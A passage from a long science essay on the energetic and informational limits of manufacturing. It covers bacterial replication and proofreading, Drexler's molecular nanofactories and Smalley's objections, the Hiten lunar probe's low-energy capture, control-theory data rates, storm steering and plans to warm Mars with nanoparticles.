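*The minimum energy required to build a cell* gives the first figure by adding up the energy needed to assemble the genome, proteins, RNA and membrane. The real cell in broth releases about 16 times as much. The last figure, from Freitas and Merkle's survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), is much higher because a cell living on sugar has to make its own amino acids and because some of the sugar's energy stays in the finished cell. At 48 megajoules per kilogram, a bacterium falls between polyethylene and aluminium.

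The genome has about 4.6 million base pairs, each one of four possible letters, so it holds at most 9.3 million bits, a little over a megabyte. The minimum energy needed to write that many chosen bits over random ones is 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, about 1/55,000 of the heat the cell gives off.

Growing slowly doesn't necessarily save energy either. *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* separates the energy used once to build a daughter cell from the energy used for upkeep, which grows with the time between divisions. At the same rate of upkeep, a cell that takes ten times as long to divide uses ten times as much energy on it. Slower driving reduced the losses for a glass bead in a laser trap, but the bead, unlike a cell, needed no energy for repair.

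A cell's machinery limits how fast it can divide. A ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, contains about 7,500 amino acids and adds roughly 20 a second to a growing chain, so it needs at least six minutes to make the proteins for another ribosome. Copying the genome takes about 40 minutes, but the fastest-growing cells can divide about every 20 minutes because they start the next copy before the last one is finished.

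### England's lower bound on the heat

The minimum in the table does not account for how quickly the cell grows or how long its parts last. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), Jeremy England derived a lower bound on heat that includes both. He did this by considering the reverse process, in which two cells become one cell and some food.

Suppose that a bacterium and its broth sit in surroundings at a steady temperature, with nothing else driving them. The microscopic laws of motion work equally well in both directions. If a path from one detailed arrangement of the molecules to another releases heat *Q*, it is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as the same path in reverse. Averaging over every path that leads from one cell to two gives

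*Q*/*kT* + Δ*S*/*k* ≥ ln(1/*p*)

where *Q* is now the average heat released, Δ*S* is the change in the entropy of the cells and broth, and *p* is the probability that the two-cell system returns to one cell within a division time. The less likely the reversal, the more entropy the division must produce.

Nobody can measure *p*, so England estimated the probability that all of a cell's peptide bonds break by themselves, which he argued is more likely than the cell turning back into food. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* gives about 600 years for one bond to break, so each has about a 1 in 16 million chance of breaking in 20 minutes. The probability that all 1.6 billion break is that chance raised to the power of 1.6 billion. England then squared this probability to account for a second cell falling apart. The surviving cell would normally keep growing, so the most likely way to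 end up with only one newly divided cell is for the survivor to divide early and one of its daughters to fall apart too.

This rough calculation gives a *p* of about e^(−5.3 × 10¹⁰). England's published figure is e^(−6.7 × 10¹⁰), which corresponds to about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules of heat. MIT News reports that real cells release at most about six times the minimum. In England's 2012 preprint, also titled *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, the factor was less than three because he had estimated the reversal to be even less likely.

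The bound depends very weakly on speed. Halving the division time to ten minutes would raise it by only about 3%, so thermodynamics would allow *E. coli* to grow much faster than it does.

### Objections to the bound

Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's relation from deterministic laws of motion and judged that it rests on serious physics. Applying it to living populations is problematic. People often take it to mean that the entropy produced per copy, in units of *k*, must be at least ln(*g*/*δ*), where *g* is the growth rate per individual and *δ* is the rate at which individuals decay.

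Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such rule can exist. A molecule that copies itself catalyzes its own production, so it must speed up the reverse reaction by the same factor. If most copies turn back into raw material without help from other copies, most new ones must also form without help, and the molecule isn't really a replicator. If other copies do help, decay depends on encounters between copies, so it has no fixed rate per individual.

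Real organisms avoid this problem because they leave waste products when they die rather than turning back into their food, so their death rate has no general connection to the heat of replication. Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula and gets a minimum of 7.6 *kT* per division. The cell actually dissipates more than 40 billion times this minimum, which is less than the energy of a single ATP molecule.

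Kolchinsky also questions England's assumption that falling apart is more likely than true reversal. In RNA copying, England's second example, the reverse reaction can remove a letter in about a minute if enough of the copying reaction's by-product is present, whereas the bond takes about four years to break by itself in water. Kolchinsky agrees that reversal is extremely unlikely for a whole bacterium, but he distrusts intuition about which of two such unlikely events is less likely.

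England's general inequality still holds, so a machine whose products almost never turn back into raw material must produce entropy to make them. The factor of six is much less reliable, because it depends on a guess about an event that nobody will ever see, and changing that guess has already doubled the factor. The factor of 16 from the table is a more trustworthy measure of a bacterium's efficiency.

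### Kinetic proofreading

A ribosome reads the genetic message three letters at a time. Transfer RNAs each carry an amino acid to the ribosome, which should accept only the one whose three letters match. A wrong transfer RNA may differ by one letter and bind almost as well. If the right one binds more strongly by an energy Δ, a single comparison accepts at least e^(−Δ/*kT*) wrong transfer RNAs for every right one, or about one per 100 when Δ is 4.6 *kT*.

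At that rate, only about 5% of proteins 300 amino acids long would have no mistakes. Bionity's *Kinetic proofreading* gives the real error rate as about 1 in 10,000, at which 97% of such proteins are correct.

Hopfield (1974), in *Kinetic Proofreading*, explained how a cell can do so much better with the same small difference in binding. In a simplified form, the process has four steps:

1. A carrier binds to the ribosome. Wrong carriers fall off about 100 times as fast as right ones, so few of them stay.
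2. A fuel molecule loses a phosphate group, which moves the bound carrier into a second state. The energy released makes this step nearly impossible to reverse.
3. The carrier has another chance to fall off, and again wrong ones do so about 100 times as fast.
4. If it is still there, the ribosome adds its amino acid to the chain.

At best, one wrong carrier in 100 survives each check, so only one in 10,000 survives both. Without the fuel, carriers could enter the second state straight from the surrounding fluid or return to the first. At equilibrium, the proportion of wrong carriers would then depend only on the binding energy, however many states there were.

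The second check also throws out some right carriers. How many depends on how long the ribosome waits before adding the amino acid:

| Right carriers that pass the second check | Reduction in errors from that check | Fuel molecules used per right carrier accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 10-fold | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50-fold | 2 |
| 9% | 91-fold | 11 |

So the machine can reach the full hundredfold improvement only if it discards nearly everything. *Energy speed accuracy relation in complex networks for biological discrimination* (Wong, Amir and Gunawardena, 2018) studies this trade-off in Hopfield's scheme and in more complicated networks.

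Hopfield, Yamane and colleagues measured the wasted fuel in *Direct experimental evidence for kinetic proofreading in amino acylation of tRNAIle* (1976). They studied the enzyme that loads the amino acid isoleucine onto its carrier and sometimes picks up valine, which is slightly smaller, by mistake. The enzyme used about 1.5 ATP molecules for each correct loading and about 270 for each wrong one, because it rejected valine hundreds of times before loading it once.

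Cells check DNA further, for example with enzymes that cut out mismatched letters after copying. *E. coli* ends up with only a few mutations per thousand divisions, in a genome of 4.6 million base pairs.

### The price of steady output

Proofreading reduces wrong parts. A factory may also need its machines to run at a steady rate, and at the molecular scale random kicks from heat make them stall and slip. In 2015 Andre Barato and Udo Seifert proposed what physicists now call the *thermodynamic uncertainty relation*, which sets a price on steadiness. If a machine's output over some period has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the energy *E* that it dissipates in that period satisfies

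*E* ≥ 2*kT* × (*m*/*s*)²

A molecular motor whose total number of steps varies by 10% from run to run must dissipate at least 200 *kT* per run, about the energy from ten ATP molecules. Reducing the variation to 1% raises the minimum to 20,000 *kT*. This minimum applies to the whole run, however many steps the motor takes, so over 10,000 steps it averages 2 *kT* per step.

The relation holds for machines that run on a constant supply of fuel where friction quickly damps their motion, as in a cell. Barato and Seifert later showed that a clock driven by a regular external signal can in principle be arbitrarily precise while dissipating arbitrarily little energy, not counting the energy used to produce the signal. This matters for artificial factories, where one motor could drive a huge number of small parts in step.

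### Drexler's factory

In the 1980s, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed that machines could build objects by holding reactive molecules and pressing them together at chosen places. He called this *mechanosynthesis* and worked out the engineering in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains an exchange of letters in which Drexler describes a nanofactory. Conveyors would bring molecules to tiny positioning devices, which would join them into small parts, and larger devices would assemble those into bigger ones, under computer control. The factory would contain no living cells and no swarms of free-roaming robots.

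Drexler claims that one positioning device could perform about a million chemical steps a second, 50,000 times as many as a ribosome. Small parts travel short distances, so a device scaled down a millionfold can repeat its motion a million times as often at the same speed. Chris Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* points out that one device would still need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Making a kilogram of diamond in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ devices, each placing a million atoms a second. Drexler's design is a desktop system weighing about one kilogram. Freitas and Merkle say it could copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components.

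Heat would make the atoms jiggle, but a stiff arm would limit how far they move. The tip of an arm with stiffness *K* is displaced by about √(*kT*/*K*). At room temperature and 10 newtons per metre, that is 0.02 nanometres, about an eighth of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The tip would be off by more than 0.1 nanometres roughly once in a million tries. With an arm four times as stiff, that would happen about once in 10²² tries. Unlike proofreading, a stiffer arm doesn't require extra fuel for every step, but reactions can still go wrong when the tip is in the right place.

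Freitas and Merkle report that Drexler's simplest assembler, with about 20 million atoms, could tolerate one error in 10⁸ operations. If each operation places one atom, about four in five copies would be perfect. At the ribosome's error rate, each copy would have about 2,000 errors. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. A kilogram of diamond would still have about 50 billion misplaced atoms, so the product would have to work despite them.

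### How much energy and cooling it would need

Making diamond-like material from hydrocarbons and oxygen releases energy because the hydrogen burns. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* quotes Drexler's figure of 17 megajoules released per kilogram, minus about 1.7 for the increase in order. As with copper, the thermodynamic minimum energy input is negative, and the main unknown is how much energy the machinery would waste.

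Freitas and Merkle put Drexler's most efficient production lines, which he calls mills, at about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, almost 500 times less than their figure for *E. coli* on sugar. This is about half of *kT* per carbon atom, less than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. A mill this efficient would not have enough energy to check every atom and erase the result. Its accuracy would have to come from stiff machinery and from rejecting whole faulty blocks. It would also have to recover and reuse nearly all the energy that each reaction released.

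Physics doesn't forbid this, but other estimates are far higher. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter of a popular book by Drexler and two co-authors, likens the energy needed to the energy released by burning an equal mass of wood or coal, which is very roughly 15 to 30 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas and Merkle assume that their own assembler design loses the full energy of every bond it makes. Their figure of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per carbon atom comes to 56 megajoules per kilogram of diamond, slightly more than the figure for the bacterium on sugar. The estimates range from 0.1 to 56 megajoules per kilogram, depending mostly on how much of the reaction energy the machine can recover.

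Cooling looks manageable at Drexler's pace of a kilogram an hour. If a factory turned all 15 megajoules of net reaction energy per kilogram into heat, it would have to shed about 4.3 kilowatts. Water flowing at a tenth of a litre a second and warming by ten degrees could carry that away. A kilogram (dry mass) of *E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes gives off heat at about the same rate.

Heat would make working faster much harder, and could limit production well before the speed of the arms did. At a million atoms a second, Drexler's simplest assembler would process its own mass in 20 seconds. A kilogram of such machines that lost 15 megajoules per kilogram of product would give off about 770 kilowatts. With Freitas and Merkle's higher figure for the loss per kilogram, it would give off almost 3 megawatts.

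### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought molecular assemblers were impossible. In 2001 he argued that a manipulator would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Freitas and Merkle note that these objections apply to mechanosynthesis, which is building molecules by mechanically positioning atoms, and not to self-replication, which bacteria do all the time.

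Drexler answered in an open letter that his designs had never used such fingers. Atoms in a molecule stay attached to their neighbours, so a machine only needs to position the molecule. Enzymes and ribosomes also carry out chemical reactions without fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said that enzymes need water and that a water-based machine can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He asked how the machine would detect its own errors and replace damaged tools, and what chemistry it would use if it worked without water. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that holding two molecules in the right position would strongly catalyze their reaction and keep them from reacting with other molecules, and that computers and spare parts would deal with errors.

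In his last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but not the one you want. He argued that to get the right reaction, all their atoms have to move along a particular path, which takes a carefully shaped group of surrounding atoms. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would suit Drexler's method.

Smalley's claim about water went too far. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in June 2004 that no scientist he knew of had been willing to endorse it. By then, researchers had used the single-atom tip of a scanning probe microscope to pull chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon in a vacuum. But Smalley's point about the length of the list is a good one. Drexler's reply depends on "suitably chosen reactants", and only experiments or very reliable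 calculations can show how many exist. A factory that makes many kinds of parts needs many reactions, and each has to work almost every time.

### The 2006 review and later experiments

The US Congress asked for an assessment of whether molecular self-assembly, in which random motion brings parts into place, could work as a manufacturing method. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that it could for materials and moderately complex devices. One of its examples is the bacterial ribosome, whose roughly 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA assemble spontaneously in a test tube under the right conditions.

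However, simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of joining wrongly, about 37% of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about 1 in 20,000 of those with 10,000 parts will be. Cooling the mixture reduces errors but soon makes assembly too slow. Complicated products therefore need sorting, purification or guided motion between stages, as in cells and ordinary factories.

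The committee also considered Drexler's proposal for molecular factories and found that his arguments used accepted science but lacked experimental demonstrations of many key ideas. It found that researchers could model a structure as stable without knowing how to build it. It concluded that the speed, error rates and thermodynamic efficiency that such factories might eventually reach could not "be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding research that could connect the theory to experiments.

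Laboratories have since made progress on several of the pieces. In 2012 a team led by Michelle Simmons in Australia used a scanning probe to build a transistor around one phosphorus atom, placed to within one atomic site in a silicon crystal. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular ring that travels along a thread, picks up amino acids in order and joins them into a short chain. Each machine took about 12 hours to form a bond, while a ribosome forms about 20 a second. But some 10¹⁸ of the machines worked at once and produced milligrams of the chain.

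Researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies came closer to Drexler's idea in 2025. They reported that specially designed molecules fixed to a silicon surface could repeatedly pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope tip, in a reaction that depends on mechanical positioning. This is only one reaction, and a general-purpose factory would also have to add carbon and other atoms, millions of times, to build its own tools. In a 2026 essay on forecasting, Epoch AI still treated molecular nanotechnology as something nobody could build.

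### From a bacterium to a factory for anything

Bacteria resolve some of the doubts about Drexler's proposal. They show that self-copying molecular machinery can exist, and that it can double its mass in 20 minutes using less energy per kilogram than producing aluminium takes. The machinery works despite thermal motion, and only about one cell in 2,000 dies per generation. It can replace damaged parts, so they don't need to be perfect.

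But a ribosome makes only chains, from about 20 standard amino acids, and the finished chains mostly fold into shape by themselves. Nothing in *E. coli* builds a rigid block of diamond or a silicon chip. Changing the genome can produce a different protein, but it cannot by itself make the ribosome join arbitrary molecules in three dimensions. Drexler's factory would need different reactions, and the bacterium provides no evidence that they would run a million times a second with one error in 10¹⁵.

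Every *E. coli* comes from an earlier one, so bacteria don't show how to build the first machine. When researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with a minimal synthetic genome in 2016, they put the DNA into an existing cell, which supplied the ribosomes and membrane needed to read it. The first nanofactory would have to be built without an earlier one. Drexler suggests using self-assembled molecular machines to build slightly better ones, and repeating this until the machines can work without a liquid.

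Intelligence could make a large difference here. Software can search for suitable reactions and tool designs, but as with the AI searches for ammonia catalysts, someone still has to make the tools, test the reactions and find out which calculations were wrong.

Once the first self-copying machine worked, growth could be quick. One *E. coli* cell would need about 52 doublings to become a kilogram of dry bacteria, which would take 17 hours at its fastest pace if food and oxygen never ran short. Drexler's simplest assembler would need about 61 doublings to reach a kilogram, which would take less than three days at one doubling an hour. So almost all the uncertainty about timing is in how long the first machine would take to build, and we have no estimate of that from the physics of heat and errors.

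## A lunar probe and a plan to warm Mars: steering energy that is already there

Smelters, ammonia plants and bacteria have to supply the energy their products need. In some jobs, the energy is already flowing past and the engineer only has to redirect it, as a sailor does with the wind. This can take far less energy than the result contains.

### Hiten's second route

In January 1990, Japan's Institute of Space and Astronautical Science launched a 197-kilogram probe called Hiten into a long, narrow orbit around the Earth that would carry it past the Moon. The rocket left it 50 metres per second too slow, so the far end of its orbit was 290,000 kilometres from Earth instead of the planned 476,000, and controllers had to correct this. On its first pass of the Moon, Hiten released a small orbiter, Hagoromo. Hagoromo's transmitter failed, so nobody could confirm that it had entered lunar orbit.

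Edward Belbruno and James Miller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, heard of the failure and worked out how to send Hiten itself into lunar orbit. Hiten had too little fuel for the usual route, but Belbruno had been using computers to find routes that needed less. In June 1990 he sent the Japanese agency an unsolicited proposal. The agency flew a version of the proposed route, and on 2 October 1991 the Moon's gravity captured Hiten without a braking burn.

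The usual route, a *Hohmann transfer*, takes about three days. One burn near Earth stretches the craft's orbit until it just reaches the Moon's distance. The craft arrives moving about 830 metres per second slower than the Moon and will fly past unless it brakes. A burn removes more energy when the craft is moving faster, so the craft fires its engine close to the lunar surface, where it is falling fast. Slowing by about 145 metres per second there is enough for capture.

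Belbruno and Miller's route makes that burn unnecessary. *A method for the construction of a lunar transfer trajectory* (1991) gives a saving of 100 to 200 metres per second in speed change, or 5 to 10% of the propellant. With ordinary small thrusters, a probe of Hiten's launch mass would burn about 13 kilograms of propellant to change its speed by 150 metres per second. But the trip by this route took five months, about fifty times as long as the direct route.

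The capture was also temporary. Without friction or a burn, orbital motion can run in reverse, so a craft that coasts into orbit can coast out again. The controllers put Hiten into a longer-lasting lunar orbit in February 1993. That orbit was also unstable, and in April they used the last of the fuel to crash the probe on the near side of the Moon, where people could observe the impact.

### Why small pushes went so far

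When a craft has almost enough speed to escape from Earth, a small change in speed greatly changes how far it climbs. Hiten's launch left it 50 metres per second too slow, less than half a percent of its speed near Earth, and this shortened its orbit by 186,000 kilometres. In March 1991, controllers steered Hiten through the top of the atmosphere at 11 kilometres per second. The air slowed it by 1.7 metres per second, which lowered the far end of its orbit by 8,665 kilometres.

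The low-fuel route uses this sensitivity together with the Sun's gravity. A small push near Earth sends the craft roughly 1.5 million kilometres out, almost four times as far as the Moon. There the Sun's tidal pull, the difference between its pull on the craft and its pull on the Earth, is about two-thirds as strong as Earth's gravity. The craft is moving at only about 50 metres per second, so it stays there for weeks. To fall back no closer than the Moon's orbit, it needs a sideways speed of about 330 metres per second. The Sun's tide can add up to about 230 metres per second in a month if the craft is on the correct side of the Earth. The craft then meets the Moon slowly enough to be captured.

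The energy came from the motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon, which lost an immeasurably small amount of it. Belbruno and Miller's calculation showed where Hiten had to be, and when, for those motions to supply that energy. Without the calculation, an engineer with the same probe and fuel might never have reached lunar orbit.

### How fast a controller has to learn

The sensitivity that lets small pushes have large effects also magnifies errors. A controller never knows exactly where the craft is, and only new measurements can reduce that uncertainty, which grows as fast as the effect of a push.

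The *data-rate theorem* gives the slowest rate of information that will do. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) credits it to the engineers Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews several later versions. For a system that moves in steps, it requires

*R* > Σ log₂|*λ*ᵢ|

where *R* is the number of bits that reach the controller per step. Each *λ*ᵢ is the factor by which an error in one independent direction grows in a step, and the sum includes only the factors greater than one. The reasoning matches the Touchette–Lloyd bound, under which one bit of observation removes at most one extra bit of disorder, but here the instability keeps creating new disorder.

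Suppose a cart's distance from its target doubles at every step unless a motor corrects it, and the controller has measured the cart's position to within 8 centimetres. After one step without a measurement, the uncertainty is 16 centimetres. A one-bit measurement, showing whether the cart is in the left or right half of that range, brings it back to 8. Without measurements, the uncertainty would reach 82 metres after ten steps. With one bit every second step, it would reach 2.6 metres. A stronger motor wouldn't help, because the controller would lack the information needed to push the cart in the right direction.

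The minimum rate of information needed for control is often tiny. Balancing a weight on top of a light rod one metre long takes at least 4.5 bits per second, and a ten-centimetre rod takes 14 because it falls faster. Near the balance points 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, an error in a spacecraft's path doubles in about 16 days. Its controllers need only about one bit every 16 days for each unstable direction, and a single radio fix supplies far more.

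Meeting the minimum data rate only keeps the error from growing without limit. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* shows that random disturbances don't change this minimum, but they do increase the data needed to hold the error below a chosen size. The theorem also assumes that the controller has an accurate model of the system. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) covers controllers whose models are only approximate. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (2026) shows that the measurements must also carry information about the unstable motions at the minimum rate, so a fast connection can't make up for an instrument that measures the wrong thing.

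### Steering storms

A mature hurricane releases heat at roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 180 times the world's average rate of electricity generation, so nobody can stop one by force. But the atmosphere, like Hiten's orbit, magnifies small changes. The meteorologist Ross Hoffman therefore suggested that well-chosen small pushes might alter a storm's development.

Simulations support the idea in principle. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) tested a controller in Lorenz-96, a very simple model of weather around a circle of latitude. The controller ran slightly different forecasts and used them to choose pushes that would avoid an approaching extreme. Small, intermittent pushes at a few places were enough. With fewer forecasts, the controller needed larger pushes, so in this model better knowledge reduced the force required.

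Other researchers have studied more realistic weather. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) calculated changes to the water vapour in the lowest layer of air around a simulated tropical cyclone over two days, and compared the storm's central pressure with that of an untouched storm. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for useful pushes with AI forecasting models, which run much faster than conventional ones. But an AI model trained on natural weather might respond to an artificial push differently from the real atmosphere.

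A change that is small in a simulation can also take a great deal of energy to produce in the real atmosphere. Adding one gram of water vapour to each kilogram of air, in a layer 100 metres deep and 100 kilometres on each side, means evaporating 1.2 million tonnes of water, which takes about 70 gigawatts over 12 hours.

The raw data rate is probably not the main barrier. If the atmosphere had a million independent unstable patterns, each doubling once a day, the theorem would require only 12 bits per second. Weather satellites send far more, though much of it is repetitive, and some of the patterns that matter are too small for them to detect.

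Forecasters' incomplete knowledge of the present weather is a bigger problem. If errors double every two days, a push made 20 days ahead grows about a thousandfold, but so does every error in the starting measurements. Nobody can predict what the push will do unless it is larger than those errors or the controller keeps measuring and correcting. Radio tracking measures a spacecraft's speed to a fraction of a centimetre per second, so a push of one metre per second stands out. Wind estimates can easily be off by a metre per second across regions with no instrument nearby, and changing the wind by that much over such a region would take an enormous machine.

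It is also hard to tell whether an attempt to alter a storm has worked. In Project Stormfury, which ran from the 1960s to the early 1980s, American aircraft dropped silver iodide into hurricanes to freeze some of their water and weaken the winds. Some of the storms did weaken, but researchers later found that untreated storms often weaken in the same way, and that hurricanes contain too little of the supercooled water the method depends on. Engineers can confirm that a lunar probe has entered orbit, but researchers have no identical untreated storm to compare with a treated one. Nobody can yet steer a storm dependably, though Japan's Moonshot programme aims to find ways to reduce heavy rainfall by 2050.

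### Warming Mars with gases

Mars averages about 210 kelvin, or −63°C. It absorbs about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) gives 35 kelvin as the rough warming needed for a summer that melts ice over large areas. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface 35 kelvin warmer would radiate another 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. Supplying that power with electric heaters would take about 4,000 times the world's electricity generation.

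A greenhouse gas can produce the same warming by slowing the escape of heat that sunlight has already delivered. In a 1991 *Nature* paper, Christopher McKay, Owen Toon and James Kasting discussed how people might make Mars habitable. Strong artificial greenhouse gases could begin the warming, and frozen carbon dioxide would then evaporate and add to it.

Mars seems to lack the materials to make enough greenhouse gas to warm it. In *Terraforming Mars*, Turyshev (2026) takes 20 millibars, about a fiftieth of Earth's air pressure, as a representative amount of carbon dioxide that people could release there, and finds that it would warm the planet by less than 10 kelvin. Producing all the needed warming with fluorocarbons would take more than 100 billion tonnes, according to Kite and colleagues, and nobody knows of an adequate source of fluorine on Mars.

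### Dust that works like an antenna

*Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles* (Ansari, Kite and colleagues, 2024) proposed using metal dust instead. Carbon dioxide blocks infrared light at wavelengths near 15 micrometres, but much of Mars's heat escapes at around 10 and 22. A metal rod about half as long as a wavelength of light interacts strongly with that light, as a radio antenna does with radio waves. Ansari and colleagues calculated that aluminium or iron rods 9 micrometres long and 60 times as long as they are wide would absorb and scatter the escaping infrared. Most of the sunlight the rods scattered would continue down to the ground.

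The mass of rods needed above each square metre is roughly

*M* = 4*rρτ* / (3*Q*)

Here *ρ* is the density of the metal, *r* is the radius of a sphere with the same volume as one rod (0.38 micrometres), and *τ* measures how opaque the layer is. At *τ* = 1, the layer blocks about 63% of the infrared that rises straight up. *Q* is about 60, so a rod blocks about 60 times as much infrared as an opaque disc of radius *r* would. The result is about 20 milligrams per square metre. Ordinary dust is much less effective because its *Q* is far lower in the infrared.

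In the climate model, extensive summer melting required more, about 160 milligrams per square metre. Over the whole planet, that is 23 million tonnes, several thousand times less than the fluorocarbons. If each rod stayed up for ten years, factories would have to release 30 litres of solid metal a second, which Ansari and colleagues compare to the flow of 30 garden sprinklers. They predicted a warming of at least 30 kelvin. The plan would require digging up about 20 million cubic metres of soil a year and producing about a thousandth as much metal as industry on Earth does.

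This first model fixed the dust in place. *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (Richardson, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) simulated how winds would spread it from a single source. The dust warmed the air around it, which lifted the plume, and the warmer planet developed a stronger circulation that carried the particles between hemispheres. The warming had a time constant of about 1.1 Martian years, or two Earth years, meaning it reached about 63% of its final value in that time. When the release stopped, Mars cooled just as quickly.

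The ground responds within days, so the delay comes mainly from the time it takes to fill the atmosphere with dust. A faster computer couldn't shorten the delay, but more release sites or a higher initial release rate might.

### The energy spent and the energy held back

The dust adds no energy to Mars. It returns some of the escaping heat to the surface, which warms until as much energy leaves the planet as arrives. Dividing the extra heat that the warmer surface radiates by the power used to make the dust shows how far each joule goes:

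| Dust | Release (kg per second) | Lifetime in the air | Warming | Power to make it | Extra surface heat per joule spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium rods, Ansari and colleagues | 81 | 10 years, assumed | 30 K or more | 21 GW | 540,000 J |
| Thinner aluminium rods, Richardson and colleagues | 162 | about 2 years | about 35 K | 42 GW | 310,000 J |
| Carbon disks, Kite and colleagues | 63 | 1 year, assumed | 35 K | 5 GW | 2.6 million J |

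The aluminium rows use Richardson and colleagues' figure of 257 megajoules to extract each kilogram from Martian soil. A perfect smelter would need 29 megajoules, so better metallurgy could cut the power by at most a factor of nine. The carbon row uses an assumed 80 megajoules per kilogram to make disks of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) from carbon dioxide in the air.

These figures leave out most of the energy needed to mine the material and to shape and spread the particles, as well as the energy to build the factories. But even if the total energy needed were a hundred times higher, each joule used would still hold back more than 3,000 joules.

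Five gigawatts is modest on Earth, where a few large data centres use as much, but all the equipment working on the surface of Mars in 2026 has less than one kilowatt in total.

### Whether the dust would stay up

The power needed is inversely proportional to how long the particles last, and nobody has measured their lifetime under Martian conditions. Kite and colleagues call this lifetime the biggest uncertainty and put the minimum useful value at about four months. Natural dust storms on Mars fade in about three months.

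Collisions could be the main problem, because particles that stick together fall faster and may trap less heat. The time for half of them to disappear into clumps is

*t* = 2 / (*KN*)

where *N* is the number of particles per cubic metre and *K* is a measure of how often two of them meet. Ansari and colleagues' layer has about 10 million rods per cubic metre. For spheres, *K* is about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres per second, which gives six years. But Kite and colleagues report that long, thin particles meet about twenty times as often, which reduces six years to about four months, right at their minimum.

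Rods would also collide with natural dust. Including these collisions, Kite and colleagues estimate that metal particles would clump within weeks, and carbon disks within hours or days because the plan needs many more of them. If natural dust grains carry more than 30 electric charges each, as one model predicts, repulsion could delay clumping of the metal particles for months or years. Coatings might reduce sticking, and simulated clumps of about ten rods still trap heat well. Richardson and colleagues left clumping out of their model, so the warming they found doesn't show whether the plan would work despite it.

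In *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, Landefeld and Lesch (2026) simulated Mars with all its natural dust replaced by a single dose of aluminium nanoparticles that was never replenished. They also added a large, bright ice sheet in the Hellas Basin in the southern hemisphere. Over a Martian year, the surface averaged 3 kelvin colder than in a simulation with the same ice and natural dust. The aluminium settled out, some carbon dioxide froze, and the air pressure fell by 12%.

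That result doesn't contradict the earlier models, which release particles continuously. Natural dust causes some net warming on Mars, so a simulation that removes that dust and then lets the replacement particles settle could easily end up colder. Landefeld and Lesch say they have shown neither that the method works without limits nor that it fails outright. They do show that one large release would be useless and that keeping Mars warm would require factories to run with only short interruptions.

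Those factories would have to make particles that nobody mass-produces yet. Warming Mars by just 5 kelvin with graphene would take about 400 tonnes a day, while the largest producer can make 13. Laboratory tests have confirmed how the metal particles interact with infrared light, but nobody has shown that the carbon ones produce net warming. *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming, 2025 Workshop Summary* (2025) suggests that a warming of 30°C in 30 years is possible, but lists the danger of inhaling the particles as a risk that could rule the plan out. Stronger winds might also raise more natural dust, which would block sunlight.

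### When a joule can do the work of many

Mars's average temperature is easier to steer, in principle, than a hurricane's path because it is stable. If the planet gets a little too warm, it radiates more heat and cools, so errors shrink by themselves and the minimum information rate given by the data-rate theorem is zero. The operators could measure the temperature now and then and adjust the release over months, without having to predict next week's weather.

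But the same stability means that Mars would cool again once the dust was gone. The effects of Hiten's pushes kept growing after the engine stopped because its orbit was unstable, but the controllers had to know its path precisely to benefit. In a stable system, the builder needs less information but has to keep working to maintain the change.

Steering also can't reduce the energy that the product must contain. A breathable atmosphere on Mars would need about 8.2 × 10¹⁷ kilograms of oxygen. Turyshev puts the thermodynamic minimum for splitting it from water at 14.8 megajoules per kilogram, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ joules. Doing this in a thousand years would take 115 times the world's present electricity output, even with perfect machines. Antenna-shaped particles can't lower that minimum, because all of the energy must be stored in the separated oxygen and hydrogen.

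Plants could supply that energy from sunlight. By the workshop summary's estimate, vegetation on a warmed Mars would take about 10,000 years to build up a planetary oxygen atmosphere. At that pace, the minimum power needed is about 38 terawatts, or 0.2% of the sunlight that Mars absorbs. The builder would supply almost none of the energy to make the oxygen, but would have to keep the planet warm for longer than any civilisation has lasted.

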